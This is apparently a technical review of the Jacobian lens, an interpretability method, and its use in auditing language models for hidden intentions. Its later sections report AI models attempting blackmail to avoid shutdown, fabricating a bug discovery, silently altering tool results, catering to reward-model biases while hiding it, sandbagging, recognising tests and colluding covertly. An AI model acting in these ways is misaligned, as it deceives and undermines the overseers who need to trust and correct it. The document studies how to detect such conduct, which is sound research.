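A Jacobian from one text reflects both the model's general tendency to say a concept's word and how the model is using that concept in the text. In "7 + 5 =", strengthening the representation of seven might raise the logit for "twelve". In most other texts it would not, though it might often make "seven" more likely. Averaging over many texts is supposed to keep the general tendency and remove effects specific to one text, such as the addition in this example.

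It also discards effects that an auditor might want to know about. In each row below, a unit push along some direction changes one word's logit:

| Effect on the logit | Average | Average size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 in every context | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +2 in half of contexts, −2 in the other half | 0 | 2 |
| +10 in one context per thousand, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| +0.01 in every context | 0.01 | 0.01 |

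The effects of +2 and −2 cancel, as they can when researchers average attribution scores over prompts. Averaging also makes the rare effect of 10 indistinguishable from an effect that is negligible everywhere. If an activation has a strength of 3 along the rare direction in the one context where that direction matters, the local estimate of its effect is 30 logits, but the lens adds only 0.03 to the word's score. Recording the root mean square as well as the mean would distinguish the last two rows, whose root mean squares are 0.32 and 0.01.

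The corpus may not include the rare context at all. If the context appears in one text per thousand, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 10 has a 99% chance. Missing it matters only when the effect itself is rare. A model that seldom represents fraud may still use its usual direction for "fraud" when it does, and the lens can then list the word.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it. A quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve a vector's length, for instance, but their average is a table of zeros. They split the weight that J gives to a unit direction v into a product:

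‖J v‖ = magnitude × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

Magnitude is the size of the effect in each context and at each later position, averaged over all of them. Both consistency terms run from 0, when effects cancel completely, to 1, when they all point the same way. In the ±2 example, the magnitude is 2 and the consistency across contexts is 0. The rare effect has a magnitude of 0.01 and a consistency of 1, because no opposite effect cancels it.

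Effects can also cancel across positions, if a push raises a word's score at one token and lowers it at the next. The topic of a document affects many tokens in a similar way, so it tends to survive averaging, while grammatical information that changes from word to word tends to disappear. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to track several hidden states. How long each state persisted, or how quickly it changed, predicted where the lens would rank it. They also built variants of the lens that select faster-changing information. In four open language models, the lens's leading directions were more consistent than random ones on new text, though they fitted each lens using only one layer and one dataset.

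The cancellation is severe across many layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used an averaged Jacobian to carry activations across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, and the top word matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. But when the prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", "Italy" was still recoverable after applying the same matrix. Averaging seems to preserve a few directions on which the Jacobian acts similarly for most texts, while the rest cancel out.

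Position pairs also contribute very unevenly to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. Many of these pairs link a token to itself or to a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. When they averaged only the largest 20% of pairs, the expected intermediate words appeared in the top ten at 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7 with the full average. With only the largest 1%, the figure fell to 16.5. The full average evidently includes some noise, but not all of the less influential pairs are noise.

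### Directions the activations never take

Averaging also brings back the problem of the unused input x₂, whose gradient could be anything because x₂ was always zero. Gradient times input avoided this problem by multiplying the arbitrary gradient by zero. The J-lens can't rely on this, because a direction that is unused in one context may be used in another.

Suppose a model's activations are (a, 0) in half of all contexts, where it outputs a, and (0, b) in the other half, where it outputs b. In the first half, the second entry is always zero, so the output's gradient with respect to that entry can be any number c without affecting the output. The average gradient for the second entry over all contexts is then (1 + c) / 2. For the activation (0, 3), the model outputs 3 whatever c is, but the lens gives 3 if c is 1, 0 if c is −1, and 15 if c is 9.

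*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Under certain conditions, a smooth function's averaged Jacobian can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing the function's outputs on the activations a model actually produces. A model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine what the lens will show.

Mackey and colleagues tried to improve the lens by keeping only the part of each Jacobian that describes movement among realistic activations, but this made it substantially worse on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In the middle and late layers, the realistic parts from different texts largely cancelled each other when averaged. Much of the useful signal came from the remaining part. Training must shape that part to some extent, but nobody can check it by watching the model's ordinary outputs.

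### Finding words that researchers already knew

To measure the lens's accuracy, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model needed an intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets covered word associations, facts that take two steps to recall, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and spelling mistakes. For each prompt, they chose one position and checked whether the lens ranked the word in its top k at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into a score that would be 1 if the word always ranked first.

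The J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for associations and two-step facts, but substantial for the rest. The tuned lens found almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

The comparison is fair because all three lenses had the same chances. But counting success at any layer is a generous standard, since with 25 layers and k = 10, the word can appear in any of up to 250 entries for each prompt. The researchers also knew which word to look for and where. An auditor who scans every layer and position for anything suspicious has many more chances to find a striking word by luck.

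They then removed the J-lens vector for the intermediate word on the two-step facts, which changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. They also swapped pairs of words, such as "spider" and "ant". To do this, they measured how strongly the activation points along each word's vector and exchanged the two numbers, leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6 when asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has.

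Swaps often fail, however. *J-Space* swapped one country for another, such as France for China, and checked whether the answers about capitals, languages and continents changed to match. They did in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

Pushing along J-lens vectors predictably changes output words, since the vectors come from effects on those words. A better test is whether they do so more effectively than other directions that carry the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues approximated the average activation for a concept with 16 J-lens vectors. This J-lens part typically held only 6% to 7% of the concept's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another, keeping every change the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-lens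 part, and in 5% when they used the remainder. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues allows for this, because how much an averaged Jacobian amplifies a direction does not depend on how much activations vary along it.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that removing the J-lens direction for a false answer corrected 11 answers from Minerva-7B. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word or the direction for the true answer corrected none. The exact count is unreliable because the automatic scoring sometimes counted an answer as corrected when it had already been right or was still false.

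### The number of texts and other design choices

With as few as 10 texts, the lens already beat the other two lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and using 1,000 improved it modestly. For a model with 4,000 entries, 10 texts take 40,000 backward passes instead of the 4 million needed for 1,000 texts. The tests used familiar concepts, though, so they don't show that 10 texts are enough to pick up a rare effect.

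Gurnee and colleagues also varied how they computed the matrix:

| Choice | What they found |
|---|---|
| Stop one layer before the last | Slightly better at finding intermediate words, with fewer odd tokens in some lists |
| Hold the attention weights fixed while computing gradients | Larger effects when removing a word's direction |
| Take the median across texts instead of the mean | Broadly similar results |
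| Leave out the first few tokens, or those followed by punctuation or other non-letters | No meaningful improvement |

They also tried counting only the effect on the current token. Nanda notes in a review that these versions scored only a little better than the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. In the review's Michael Jordan example, a model may recall "basketball" as soon as it processes the name, although the word is unlikely to come next and may appear a sentence later.

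### When the average slope gives the best straight line

A linear map can approximate the later layers in different ways. The average Jacobian is the mean of many local slopes. Least squares instead looks for the single line that brings the predicted outputs closest to the real ones. Yan and colleagues showed in August 2026 that the two slopes coincide if the activations follow a normal distribution. The step from one to the other is a result called Stein's lemma:

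average of f′(h) = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope, and the formula carries over to vectors. For other distributions the slopes can differ a great deal, as they do for f(h) = h³:

| Distribution of h | Average slope | Slope of the best line |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Laplace, variance 2 (more extreme values than a normal) | 6 | 12 |

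Even in the first row, the best line doesn't fit the curve well. The variance of h³ is 15 and the line 3h accounts for 9 of it, which leaves 40% unexplained. Yan and colleagues distinguish this error, which arises because no line can follow a curve, from the error that arises because the activations aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both were larger in early layers and shrank towards the output.

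Ostrow and colleagues object that the normal distribution is a poor model of transformer activations, which have heavy tails and a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The formula also treats the final state as a function of one activation, but in a transformer that state depends on other positions too. In the earlier example where c always equals 2h, the best-fitting line has a slope of 3 and the gradient is 1, even if h is normally distributed.

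If the J-lens were close to the best linear fit, its lists should look much like those of a trained linear map. The tuned lens is such a map, though with a somewhat different training target, and its tendency to go straight to the answer suggests that the J-lens is not close to the best linear fit in practice. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues fits this difference better, since it describes which effects survive averaging without requiring J to predict the output well.

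### What a list of words leaves out

Every entry in the list is a single token, so the lens can show a concept's name only if the model's vocabulary has a token for it. "Photosynthesis" shows up at best as the fragment "phot". Barez and colleagues note that a reader who sees only "photo" can't tell whether it stands for photoperiodism or some other word. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", and Nanda and colleagues found them near the top of the list on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. Another model may represent the same thing but have no token that would reveal it.

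Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to get around this. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that break off just before the word, averaged the activations at that point, and found the direction that best distinguishes them from the activations before other words. The lens works about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer, and a few irrelevant words keep appearing. They also trained a second model to describe activations in short phrases, which takes much more work.

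The list also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs or that eight spiders have legs. "User", "lie" and "assistant" don't show who is lying to whom, which is a serious gap if the list is used as evidence of deception.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack content the model could put into words, or whether they hold it in a form the lens misses. The errors Yan and colleagues measured make the second explanation more plausible without ruling out the first. Some lists in the middle layers make no sense either, and nobody has counted how often this happens. A reader who quotes only the lists that make sense will overstate how well the lens works.

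### Replications on other models

Nanda and colleagues fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts. They wrote new prompts for the six kinds of task and compared the intermediate word with the answer itself and with its Chinese translation, among other controls:

| Task | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated, for both reading and intervening |
| Spelling mistakes | Replicated |
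| Associations | Low scores, which they still counted as a replication because the prompts accepted only one of several sensible words |
| Two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first recall France and then Paris. If the vectors for France and Paris are similar, swapping out France may work only because it also swaps out much of Paris. The control for two-step facts tests this by comparing swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer. In some middle layers of Anthropic's models, swapping the intermediate word was clearly more effective, which counts against this explanation. It has not been ruled out for Qwen. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic could reflect a weaker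 model or mistakes in the experiment.

Wang and Reid tried the lens on transformers that reuse their layers. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output found only punctuation in the first three passes, but separate lenses aimed at the end of each pass found meaningful words from the second pass onwards. The averaged Jacobian had failed to carry the content from one pass to the next. On Huginn, which runs a block of four layers 16 times, it failed beyond about two repetitions. The lens can therefore miss words that are present, and researchers need to show that it can find a known word at the same distance before they report that nothing is there.

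An independent test on GPT-2 compared how high the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked the token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. At the remaining layer the two were effectively tied, with median ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens. Fitting the J-lens to GPT-2 Small with 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help.

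One could reply that the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that it predicts the next token worse than the other two lenses do. They regard that as "a feature rather than a defect", since the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the steps towards it. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on later tokens, whose scores it averages over by design. On GPT-2 Small, it gave the tokens at the next five offsets a probability several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. On GPT-2 Medium, the factor grew from about 140 at the nearest offset to about 1,400 at the furthest.

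That result is harder to dismiss, but the test didn't look for intermediate concepts, which a model can represent without ever writing the words for them. GPT-2 is also small, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The fairest conclusion is that nobody should assume the J-lens works on a new model before testing it on known intermediate words.

The GPT-2 test also showed that a useless lens can score fairly well by always listing common tokens such as commas, because they are often the right answer. The model's last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and on GPT-2 Small this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the median rank of the next token at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, which still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

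In another variation, the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J, and the J-lens then won at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and all were filler. Most of the remaining numbers corresponded to a couple of entries in the residual stream that are known to be very large on almost any text.

To guard against this, researchers can compare each word's score with its usual score at the same layer on unrelated texts. Suppose "secretly" ranks fifth on a suspicious prompt. If it also ranks around fifth on recipes and weather reports, its rank isn't evidence about the prompt, but if it usually ranks 8,000th, something about the prompt or the model's response to it has raised its rank.

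## Judging evidence that a model has a hidden intention

A word such as "secretly" may rank far higher on one prompt than on unrelated texts because the model has a hidden intention, but the topic of the text, vocabulary from training or suspicion of a trick could also explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts of safety tests and to two model organisms with planted behaviours. These are among the strongest published cases, but some support much stronger claims than others.

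### Blackmail in a staged company

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens while the model was processing the emails, before it wrote anything. The lists included "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail" on the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" on the shutdown announcement. At the last position before the reply, they included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

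Gurnee and colleagues interpret this last list as "consideration of coercion as a response". That may be right, but a model can consider blackmail and reject it. In 180 runs on six versions of the scenario, the unaltered model never attempted it. The words also describe the situation, and a summary of these emails would probably mention blackmail. The lists show that the activations carry information about an opportunity for blackmail, but not that the model intended to take it.

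Early in the prompt, the lens also listed "fake" and "fictional". This suggests evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To find out whether that recognition affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation", that had appeared in the lens's top 20 somewhere in the six prompts. They removed the J-lens directions for these tokens at every position and ran each prompt 30 times:

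| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs where the model's reasoning called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs with attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused because blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. But the intervention did change the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than a list of words.

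In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests the more boring explanation that removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing words such as "test". A model's later reasoning depends on what it has already written, so if it never writes "this is a test", it may go on to treat the threat as real, even if it still represents the situation internally as a test. Deleting the same words from its output vocabulary might have had a similar effect.

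The unaltered runs partly check whether keeping quiet about the test is enough to cause blackmail. In about 52 of them, the model didn't call the scenario a test, and none of those runs led to blackmail, compared with 7% of the altered runs. If keeping quiet were enough to produce that 7% rate, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be about 2%. Nanda also cites this result and expects that part of the effect is real. But the quiet runs may have come mostly from one or two of the six prompts, so differences between prompts could affect the comparison. Two better tests would be to block the words in the output without changing the activations and, separately, to remove the directions for 28 unrelated words.

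The case therefore supports the claim that the model uses something in those directions when it decides how to act, though it is somewhat unclear what. The best evidence of intent is in the 13 runs themselves, where the model sometimes wrote, in text that can be read without a lens, that blackmail was its only option.

### Several meanings of "fake"

The word "fake" turns up in several of these audits, and it probably tracks something different in each:

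| Where the lens listed "fake" | What it probably tracks |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reads the emails in the blackmail test | Suspicion that the scenario is staged |
| Opus 4.5 reads search results that an auditor made up | Suspicion that someone planted false text |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a bug, inserts one and reports it as a discovery | The model's own fabrication |
| The organism trained in cheating starts a credit-card function | A tendency to cheat, or the vocabulary of cheating |

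In the second case, the false results claimed that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported progress in interpretability that it had invented. For the false results, the lens listed "injection", "fraud" and "poison" as well as "fake". This suggests the model had taken them for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it. Nanda found this very impressive because he would not have thought of that explanation from the transcript. The explanation accounts for why the model ignored the false results, but not for why it invented others.

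The inserted bug is the closest of these cases to an intention. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, then "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. The model then carried out the deception. This timing makes the example more persuasive than the blackmail lists, where no blackmail followed. But Gurnee and colleagues present it as a single example from an audit. To judge how strong the evidence is, we would need to know how often "fake" appears on "add" when a model adds a genuine bug fix.

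In another transcript, the lens listed "hiding" as a model called a tool. The tool then returned a wrong answer, which the model silently replaced with the right one. Gurnee and colleagues trace the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Although "hiding" looks like a sign that the model planned to conceal the substitution, it appeared before the wrong answer came back.

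The same words can also appear because the model recognizes that a statement is wrong. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reads Qwen3-8B through the J-lens and counts how many of the top ten tokens are on a list of 50 words. The list includes "false", "wrong", and Chinese words for "fake", "forged" and "deceive". The paper uses this count as a measure of falsity, where a high count means that the model represents something as untrue. An auditor looking for deception could easily have taken the same words as evidence of intent.

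These readings differ on when "fake" should appear. If it tracks a topic, it should appear when the model honestly writes a program to detect fraud. If it tracks suspicion, it should appear when the prompt contains false text, whatever the model does next. If it tracks the model's own dishonesty, it should appear when the model fabricates a result in a conversation that never mentions fraud, and disappear when the model does the same task honestly.

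### Cheating that a model has only read about

The organism in the credit-card case went through several stages of training, so we can see when the words appeared. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and the other half showed a test the code had to pass. At the start of each reply, they counted words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" in the lens's top ten.

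At a forced "I", the control showed almost none of these words, while the version that had only read about coding cheats already showed many. That version had not yet received any reward for cheating, so reading alone can produce much of the signal. It is close to the control needed to tell whether the words reflect a goal or only a learned vocabulary, but it isn't perfect, because the documents may also have made the model somewhat more willing to cheat.

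Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, which may be because the model became more likely to cheat or just because it had more practice with the subject. Removing the directions and counting how often the model cheats would help distinguish these explanations. So far, the result is evidence that the activations carry information about cheating, but not that the model uses this information when it writes code.

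The signal was strongest at the word "I", which the researchers had forced the model to write, and weaker over the first 20 tokens it generated freely. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this case because he suspects that such broad misbehaviour has a prominent direction in the activations, which would make it easy to detect by other means.

### A model that caters to its graders

The second organism comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which describes how a team at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it thinks reward models rate highly, even when it knows the ratings are flawed. Reward models score other models' answers during training. The organism was trained on documents about their supposed biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and learned to cater to some of these biases while hiding that it did so. Four teams then investigated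 the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its internal features.

Gurnee and colleagues later read the J-lens at the start of this organism's replies. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the top 25 on requests for recipes, on questions about the model itself, and even on "What is 17 times 23?" In a control model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word in the organism.

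The difference between the two models is clear, but the researchers already knew which two words to look for. An auditor would have seen them among "ai", "chat", "assistant", "bot" and "prompt", and might have passed over them. Anthropic's researchers had a similar doubt about an internal feature they found in their published open replication of the organism. Since they didn't run a blind audit, they were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped anyone discover the goal.

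The multiplication question offers no chance to please a reward model, so the words can't reflect a plan for that reply. They might reflect a goal that is always present, or be a side effect of training on so many documents about reward models. Nanda was very impressed that the lens revealed such an unexpected idea, but he suspects that model organisms can be unusually easy to read, because this kind of training may make a model constantly represent its narrow subject. A goal that emerged by accident in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

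### What suppressing the goal features changed

In 2025, Anthropic researchers had gone further with a model trained towards the same objective, by testing whether such representations affected its behaviour. They used attribution graphs, which show how internal features contribute to one another on the way to a single output token. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method, builds these graphs from a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component takes the place of the MLP blocks. For each prompt, the attention weights and normalisation factors stay fixed at the values they had in the original run, much as in Golden's frozen models. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear:

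contribution of s to t = activation of s × gradient of t's input with respect to s

The graphs showed that features for reward-model biases were active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, which fits the later J-lens result on 17 times 23. The researchers then suppressed these features and looked at what the model wrote:

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
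| Following a poem with a rhyme about writing it | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911 after listing law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The best evidence for a goal in any of these studies comes from a model that added rhymes about its poems and mentioned 911, although nobody had trained it to do either. It had only seen text saying that reward models favour such responses. Suppressing one group of features reduced both behaviours, along with two that training had reinforced. To support a claim that a model has a goal, researchers need to show that it generalises to new behaviours in this way and that the behaviours change together.

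The chocolate answer shows that a goal and a habit can coexist. In the graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from features that respond to recipes in general, and only a little from the bias features. The researchers think training had also created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed this answer, but an auditor shouldn't assume that removing a goal will always remove the habits that training built around it.

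The whole table could also be explained if the features hold the model's knowledge of what reward models rate highly, rather than its intention to please them. Someone who forgets a friend's favourite food will stop cooking it, however much they want to please the friend. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to tell the model that reward models now penalise chocolate. If it is aiming for high ratings, it should start leaving chocolate out, but if it has only learned a list of things to add, it may carry on as before.

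Another limitation of attribution graphs is that, with attention weights fixed, they show what information each head moved but not why it attended to a particular token. Later work at Anthropic examined a model that withheld a correct answer when the question seemed harmful. The heads that select an answer often attended to the wrong option, and a feature associated with refusal reduced attention to the right one. A graph with fixed attention would trace the wrong answer to the option the heads copied, but omit the refusal feature's influence on where they attended. The researchers who studied the hidden goal warned that their method was quite likely to miss computations that matter for safety.

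Attribution can at least help researchers decide which features to test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use it to look for the features behind a model's misaligned answers. In earlier work, their group started with the features whose activity changed most during a problematic round of training. For a model organism like the one in the credit-card case, those features would probably include many that represent newly learned vocabulary and have no effect on the answer being studied.

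### The lens as a source of hypotheses

Nanda recommends running the J-lens early in an investigation to generate hypotheses, but is much less confident that it can confirm them. He expects many false positives and would like someone to measure how many. A method for generating hypotheses can be useful even if most of them are wrong, as long as each is easy to check. For example, an auditor could replace the made-up search results with genuine ones and see whether "injection" disappears from the list.

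Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated auditor, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, which judged 18 claims about what a model had represented in six transcripts. The auditor could request the lens's top 25 words from one layer at any token. Another model scored each judgement out of ten, with half the points for the right answer and half for the evidence. The researchers compared this auditor with one that used natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a written description.

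The two did about equally well on four of the six transcripts. The lens did worse on the other two, scoring 6.0 against 9.9 in a case where the model unexpectedly replied in Russian, and 4.5 against 10.0 in a case of reward hacking. In the reward hacking case, the model was shown a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when the user asked for an odd number. One claim was that the model suspected a test. The lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor called weak evidence for that claim.

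That cautious judgement seems a fair description of those three words, but it lost points because the answer key listed the model as suspecting a test. The key came from earlier work with NLAs, so the comparison favours them, and nobody has independently established whether the judgement was wrong. Training automated auditors to be more confident because of such a score would be a mistake.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to score evaluation awareness. They averaged the log probabilities that the lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", then subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. When they rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all 11, and clearly on eight. But six of the 16 evaluations they examined scored no higher than ordinary conversations with users.

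The score was compared with NLA descriptions at about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts to test how well it picked out individual moments of recognition. The NLAs had flagged 198 of these positions. On a sample, the score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position had about an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one (guessing would give 50%). But a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the remaining positions would produce about 4,700 false alarms and at most 198 correct detections. An auditor would need a second, less resource-intensive way to filter the results.

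### Organisms that provide an answer key

Two readouts can agree and both be wrong, so it is better to check them on a model whose output shows whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built one from Qwen3.5-27B in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained it on documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it not to mention the test or the sign in its written reasoning.

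How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told about its situation. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the model was told in the system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation. When the model was told that it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested this way.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the activations just before the model began to reason. They used lenses and probes fitted on the original model, which had never learned what the sign means. One lens readout used the two words from Gurnee and colleagues, "fictional" and "simulation". Another took a longer list, including "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", and compared it with words for real use, such as "customer" and "deployment":

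| Prompts | AUC with two words | AUC with longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning tasks | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Harmful requests with added test cues | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Agent tasks edited to hint at a test | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns used the same activations and the same lens, so changing the words was enough to move the result from near chance to moderately good. This may be because this organism responds mostly to questions that look like an exam. A multiple-choice question isn't fictional or simulated, so a model could recognise the format without representing the words "fictional" or "simulated". When an auditor finds nothing with a word list, the words may have been chosen for a different kind of test.

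Even 0.717 is probably too high, because the longer lists were the best of 22 readouts on these same prompts. The reasoning tasks also had a shortcut, since their prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

The probes did no better. The best of ten had a median AUC of 0.661, but 5% of neutral directions would reach about 0.692 when the researchers chose their layers the same way. Without that control, someone might have reported 0.661 as a modest success.

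Some of the apparent errors by the lens and the probes may be errors in the answer key. On one set of agent tasks, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of cases even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so a missing sign doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test.

### Agents that collude

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, looked for hidden cooperation between agents. In their main experiment, four copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash work on a task together, and in some runs two of them have private instructions to work against it. Just before each colluding agent replied, the researchers checked the lens for words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. They then checked the same agents with honest instructions:

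| Words in the lens's top ten | Colluding, of 100 | Honest, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three groups | 86 | 33 |
| Concealment | 14 | 1 |
| Remorse | 51 | 3 |

The alarm flagged a third of the honest agents. If 10 agents in 1,000 were colluding, it would flag about 9 of them and 327 honest ones. Words of remorse, such as "regret" and "apologies", would do better, flagging about 5 colluders and 30 honest agents. But Molinari and Bettineschi chose these words from those that were unusually common in the same colluders' lists, so they would probably flag a smaller share of new colluders.

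The colluders had also just read an instruction to mislead people, so the words might come from reading it rather than from deciding to obey it. One could separate these explanations by giving agents the same instruction and comparing those that obey with those that refuse.

A second experiment tested whether an agent uses what the lens finds. In a card game, one agent passes the state of the count to its partner through innocent-sounding remarks. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the partner's J-lens directions for "HOT" and "Negative" with each other at every position except the last, where the model gives its answer. The partner then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words left the figure at 2% or less.

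This is good evidence that the intervention has a specific effect, but the researchers measured the effect by which of the words "negative", "neutral" and "hot" the model was most likely to write. J-lens directions come from averages that include effects on later tokens, so adding more of the "HOT" direction early on might make "hot" more likely at the end without changing the model's understanding of the signal. The random words weren't possible answers, so that control can't rule this out. Whether the partner's bets also change would be a better test.

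Another detector needs no list of suspicious words. It looks for pairs of agents that share concepts with each other more than with the rest of the group. Across four models, it had an average AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples of collusion. On tasks where the agents had different roles, its AUC fell to 0.519. Honest agents with related jobs also share concepts that the others lack, so shared concepts don't indicate collusion in that setting.

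### Probes trained to detect lies

If labelled examples are available, a trained probe is the natural alternative to the lens. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts and trained probes on 152,980 of them. Half of the 163,016 transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something the model has reason to know. The researchers call these statements knowing falsehoods and deliberately make no claim about intent.

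The hidden-goal test uses eight model organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B. After an organism denies having a particular goal, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The same denial can be a lie from one organism and true from another, so a reader can't tell which it is from the text alone. On five of the organisms, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997.

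One organism steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt marks them as enterprise customers. The researchers asked it about this goal in both situations:

| System prompt | AUC | Denials flagged, at a 2% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free customer | 0.75 | 2% |

For free customers, the probe flagged denials no more often than it raised false alarms. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would have cleared it. This resembles the backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary prompts, except that here the goal still leaves a detectable trace, since 0.75 is above chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers may "believe" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe can't detect it as one.

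A model organism that deliberately does badly at mathematics showed a similar pattern. The probe's AUC was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. A clean result from a lie detector therefore depends on whether the conversation has activated the relevant goal.

A simpler method did about as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the follow-up question and used only the model's output probabilities to measure how likely it was to admit the lie. Over the eight organisms, this measure had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. An auditor should try it first, since it doesn't need access to activations or training data.

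Both methods require someone to name the goal before asking about it, so they complement the J-lens well, which can suggest a goal that nobody had in mind. If the lens keeps listing "reward" and "bias", the auditor can ask the model whether it is trying to get a high score from a reward model, then test the answer if the model denies it.

### From a readout to a justified claim

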